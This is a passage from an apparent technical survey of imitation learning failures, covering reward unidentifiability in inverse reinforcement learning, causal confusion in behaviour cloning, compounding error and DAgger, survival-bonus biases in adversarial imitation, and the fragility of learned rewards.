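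In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, the demonstrator who tried to hit other cars spent 11.7% of the time in collisions. A very clumsy driver who hated collisions could have produced the same recording. If a program infers that this clumsy driver wanted to crash, and trains a skilled agent on the inferred reward, the agent will seek out the crashes the driver was trying to avoid.

The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward, and find that some of the simplest explanations are useless:

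- a reward of zero, with a planner that always produces π;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the person did in each state, with a planner that maximises the immediate reward;
- a reward of −1 for whatever the person did, with a planner that minimises the immediate reward.

A realistic account of human goals and biases would probably need a longer program than any of these. Reversing both its reward and its planner produces an equally good explanation of about the same length that attributes the opposite goals to the person. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one that makes the realistic account very short.

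Armstrong and Mindermann accept that inverse reinforcement learning can work well on well-specified problems, but they conclude that it needs assumptions from outside the data, such as that drivers generally don't want to crash. Designers usually know many such facts, but they have to state them formally. They can leave something out or get it wrong, as they can when writing a reward.

### Copying the wrong cue

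Behaviour cloning infers no reward, so it avoids these problems, but it can learn to predict the expert's actions from cues that didn't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Because the light and the braking almost always occur together in the recordings, a cloned policy can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. When this policy drives, it fails to brake because the light it relies on comes on only when it brakes.

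The driver's previous action can mislead a policy in the same way. Suppose a driver starts or stops braking 20 times in 1,000 steps. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts the driver's action correctly in 98% of the recorded steps, but if it starts without braking, it never brakes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread among policies that take past observations as input.

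De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of policies for MountainCar, Hopper and three Atari games. These policies needed many more demonstrations to match the original policies, or never matched them. In Pong, the extra input improved predictions on held-out recordings but lowered the score in play. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, which compared a policy that saw the car's past positions with one that didn't.

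| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policy that predicted the recordings less accurately drove better on every measure, although the collision counts varied a lot. An engineer who chose between the two by prediction error would have picked the one that drove worse.

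To find the true cues, de Haan and colleagues train one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, which gives 2ⁿ possible policies for n inputs. They then test which subset works, either by asking the expert what to do in states where the policies disagree most or by running the policies and comparing their returns. The second method needs no expert, but it does need a reward. That reward only has to rank finished policies, so a sparse task metric could be enough.

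Learning rewards from people's preferences doesn't remove the problem either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which the learned rewards also relied on the wrong cues, even with large numbers of preference comparisons.

### How small errors grow

A cloned policy that uses the right cues still makes occasional mistakes. A mistake can take it to a state that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

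To see why, take a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state. Let εₜ be the probability that the cloned policy chooses a wrong action at step t when it is in the demonstrator's states, and let ε be the average of these probabilities. Until its first mistake, the policy behaves exactly like the demonstrator. The probability that it has made a mistake by step t is at most

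ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ ≤ εT.

In the worst case, it never recovers and every later step costs 1 more than it should. The expected extra cost of any one step is therefore at most εT, and over T steps the total is at most

T × εT = εT².

Suppose a car makes a mistake on one step in a thousand and can't get back onto the road. It spends an average of 4.9 steps off the road over 100 steps, and 18.8 over 200, nearly four times as many. The corresponding upper bounds are 10 and 40. A car that could recover within one step would average 0.1 steps off the road over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

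*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) deals with this by collecting demonstrations in the states that the learner reaches. The method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on all the data so far.
2. Run the policy and ask the demonstrator what to do in each state it reaches.
3. Add the answers to the data.

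DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game, where a person supplied the correct actions, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where a planning program did. Its guarantee depends on how easily the demonstrator could recover from the learner's mistakes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* uses μ for the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's loss is then at most proportional to μT, compared with T² for cloning. If the car can always get back onto the road quickly, μ is small and the loss grows in proportion to T. But μ can be as large as T if one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than cloning's.

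The same paper shows that cloning itself often does better than the square suggests. If the policy ever departs from the demonstrator's choices in a fraction q of trajectories, it can lose at most qR, where R is the largest possible return. The older bound starts from the error rate per step and allows for the errors being spread over as many trajectories as possible. Training with the usual logarithmic loss limits q directly, and for a demonstrator who doesn't act at random, it guarantees that

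loss ≤ 4R × D²,

where D is the Hellinger distance. For a million candidate policies and 1,000 recordings, the theoretical limit on D² is about 0.037 with 99% probability, which limits the loss to about 15% of R. If only final success earns a reward, R is 1 however long the task is. If every step can earn 1, then R = T, and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

This result requires the demonstrator's policy to be among the candidates. It also assumes that one set of parameters chooses the actions at every step, as in nearly all practical systems. Dependence on the square of the task's length can return without this sharing, or when the demonstrator acts at random. In experiments on Walker2d and an Atari game, the loss didn't grow with the length of the task. The demonstrators were trained agents, though, and a network can probably copy those more easily than it can copy a person.

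Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) explain in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* why imitation can be harder for robots. A program can learn to pick exactly the right word or chess move, but it can't reproduce a motor torque to infinite precision. A policy with continuous actions is therefore always slightly wrong, and its Hellinger distance from a deterministic demonstrator can't become small. They prove that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an error of 0.001 that grows by 10% at each step reaches 13.8 after 100 steps.

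This can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance dies away on its own. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the learner's data. Each system is stable if left alone or controlled by its own demonstrator. But a smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the demonstrators closely enough will make one of the systems unstable. The result applies to every method that learns such a policy from recordings alone, including inverse reinforcement learning with no further access to the environment.

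Simchowitz and colleagues tested several policies on a system built to be hard in this way. Ordinary cloning drifted far off course. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better, and carrying out four or eight actions before taking a new observation helped further. In the long run, though, doing nothing beat every learned policy. Walker2d also has continuous actions but showed no such growth, so the theorem describes a danger in some systems, not the usual outcome.

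### Hidden bonuses in adversarial imitation

Nobody tunes ordinary recorded demonstrations to PPO or SAC, but DAgger's corrections depend on the learner because the demonstrator labels only the states that one policy reached. A different algorithm might make mistakes that those labels don't cover. Adversarial imitation also depends on the learner, and its designer must also choose a formula for turning the classifier's output into a reward.

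Here D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the demonstrator, the reverse of the notation used earlier for GAIL. GAIL's reward becomes −log(1 − D). This reward is always positive because D is between 0 and 1, so the agent gains from every extra step, as it does from a survival bonus. Another common choice, log D, is always negative, so the agent gains by ending the episode early. When D is 0.5, the two formulas give 0.69 and −0.69 per step.

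Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, measured the effect of this offset alone. They trained an agent on Hopper with −log(1 − D) and an untrained classifier that output 0.5 for every step, so the reward contained no information about the demonstrations. The agent still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the demonstrator's score and more than behaviour cloning achieved. A good result for GAIL on Hopper may therefore be partly due to the benchmark giving higher scores to longer episodes.

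The same offset does harm on a task that the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two states and a goal. The demonstrator goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A learner goes to the second state, back to the first, to the second again and then to the goal. The best possible classifier gives these steps the following rewards, using natural logarithms.

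| Step | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|
| First state to second | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Second state back to first | 0 | 0 |
| Second state to goal | 2/3 | 1.10 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the demonstrator's route has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The learner's detour has a return of

0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44.

The classifier correctly gives no reward for turning back, but the agent can then collect the reward for the first step again. The same flaw led the bicycle agent to ride in circles, though its reward was written by hand and this one is learned. With these classifier values, the direct route has the higher discounted return only if the discount factor is below about 0.73, so whether the agent copies the demonstrator depends on a setting of the learning algorithm.

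A designer could pick −log(1 − D) for tasks where survival is good and log D for tasks where speed is good. But this requires knowing something about the true reward, which the demonstrations were supposed to make unnecessary. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), comes from AIRL, an adversarial method for recovering reusable rewards. This reward can be positive or negative, but early in training the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy steps, so most rewards are negative and the agent may learn to end the episode.

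Kostrikov and colleagues attribute the problem to the agent implicitly receiving zero reward at every step after the episode ends. They add an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end and never leaves, and let the classifier learn a reward for it. If the demonstrator finishes quickly, the absorbing state is typical of the demonstrator, so the agent earns a reward for being in it. At 0.69 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted reward from that state is about 69, so the agent no longer loses reward by finishing. On two tasks with a simulated robot arm, an agent trained with −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state failed completely, despite having 600 human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. An agent trained with the complete method quickly learned to imitate them.

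### Human and machine-made demonstrations

In a much larger study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) confirmed that the absorbing state removes this bias, but found many other settings that matter. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks while varying over 50 design choices. Standardising the inputs often had a larger effect than changing the reward formula or the learning algorithm, and it could help on one task and hurt on another.

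The best choices also depended on who made the demonstrations. With recordings of trained agents, AIRL's formula worked best, and the classifier usually did better when given actions as well as states. With recordings of people, −log(1 − D) worked best, and giving the classifier actions made the results worse. Smaller classifiers and more protection against overfitting also worked better with the human recordings.

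Timing may be part of the explanation. People could stop whenever they thought they had finished, while the agent always had to act for 200 steps, so it couldn't match them exactly. If the classifier is perfect, AIRL's formula corresponds to an unlimited penalty for visiting a state the demonstrator never visited, while the penalty under −log(1 − D) is limited. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this limit makes the second formula more forgiving when an exact match is impossible.

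Only two of the environments, opening a door and hammering a nail, had usable human recordings, so these preferences may not hold elsewhere. The study is still good evidence that a method tuned on recordings of trained agents can be the wrong one for recordings of people. Researchers often use agent recordings because they are easy to produce, and tuning a method on them is a form of overfitting to the source of the demonstrations.

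Tuning also requires a way to compare settings. Orsini and colleagues used the environment's own reward, which a designer who turned to demonstrations may not have. Prediction error is a poor substitute, as the driving policies showed. The designer therefore still needs some measure of task performance, even if it is only a person's judgment of the finished policies.

### Training a new agent on a learned reward

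A learned reward may also work only for the agent that trained alongside it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this by freezing a learned reward and training a new agent on it from scratch. Its rewards were learned from simulated preferences, not demonstrations, so the experiment applies to demonstrations only indirectly.

On HalfCheetah, they varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons, for a total of one million to eight million steps, without changing the number of comparisons. Longer training improved the first agent, but new agents trained on the finished reward did worse. Both kinds of agent used SAC, so a change of algorithm can't explain the failure.

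McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained first agent produces mostly good trajectories, so the reward model learns little about bad ones. A new agent starts out behaving badly, which is where the reward is least reliable. In a second environment, the agent had to stay in one of two rooms, and the data contained little about the other room. Some reward networks wrongly gave that other room high rewards, and several new agents ended up with almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first agent.

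Demonstrations are likely to have the same gap, because a competent person rarely visits bad states. But McKinney and colleagues cite one inverse reinforcement learning method whose rewards trained new agents to the demonstrator's level, so the failure isn't inevitable. A designer who needs only a policy can keep the first agent and discard the reward. Anyone who plans to reuse the reward should test it on a new agent, and preferably with a different algorithm too.

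### Better data and mixed feedback

Many of these failures come from states that the demonstrator never visited, so the obvious remedy is to record demonstrations in more of them. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning avoids severe compounding error if the demonstrations are spread widely enough and the demonstrator keeps the system stable. A driving instructor could, for example, start some recordings with the car slightly out of its lane. The demonstrations have to include the states that the learner's mistakes lead to, some of which may be too dangerous to record.

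Generating extra demonstrations by computer is cheaper than collecting them. In *SD2AIL*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to produce artificial demonstrations and added them to the real ones in adversarial imitation. Their method's average return on Hopper was 3,441, which beat the best earlier method by 89, or less than 3%. This is weak evidence that artificial demonstrations cover situations the real ones miss. The tests were all in simulation, and a model trained on competent behaviour has little basis for showing how to recover from mistakes the demonstrator never made.

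People can also supply information about why they acted. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup from recordings in which the cup always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the bowl instead of the cup, and more recordings of the same arrangement wouldn't reveal the error. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked during the demonstration to steer a cloned policy towards the relevant parts of the image. Combining this method with an earlier remedy, which hides objects at random during training, worked better than the earlier remedy alone. Gaze would help the robot ignore the bowl, but it may not help a driving policy ignore the brake light, because a driver might well glance at it.

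An agent that practises gives the learning method examples of its own mistakes without anyone recording them. The 2025 language-model experiments by Cai and colleagues support this. Their smallest model lost its advantage over cloning in general mathematics when they removed the store of its earlier answers.

Preferences or a partly correct reward can supply information that demonstrations lack. The 2025 reward repairs by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could use demonstrations for their reference policy, but a random policy worked about as well, so the improvement came mainly from the comparisons and the written reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient could also be used to check rewards inferred from demonstrations, though nobody seems to have tested this. A person could rank recorded successes against a few deliberate failures, such as a crash and a car that never moves, and the designer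 could check whether the inferred reward produces the same ranking. Rankings alone may not be enough, since the weights fitted to them in the 2026 Lunar Lander study did worse than the standard written reward.
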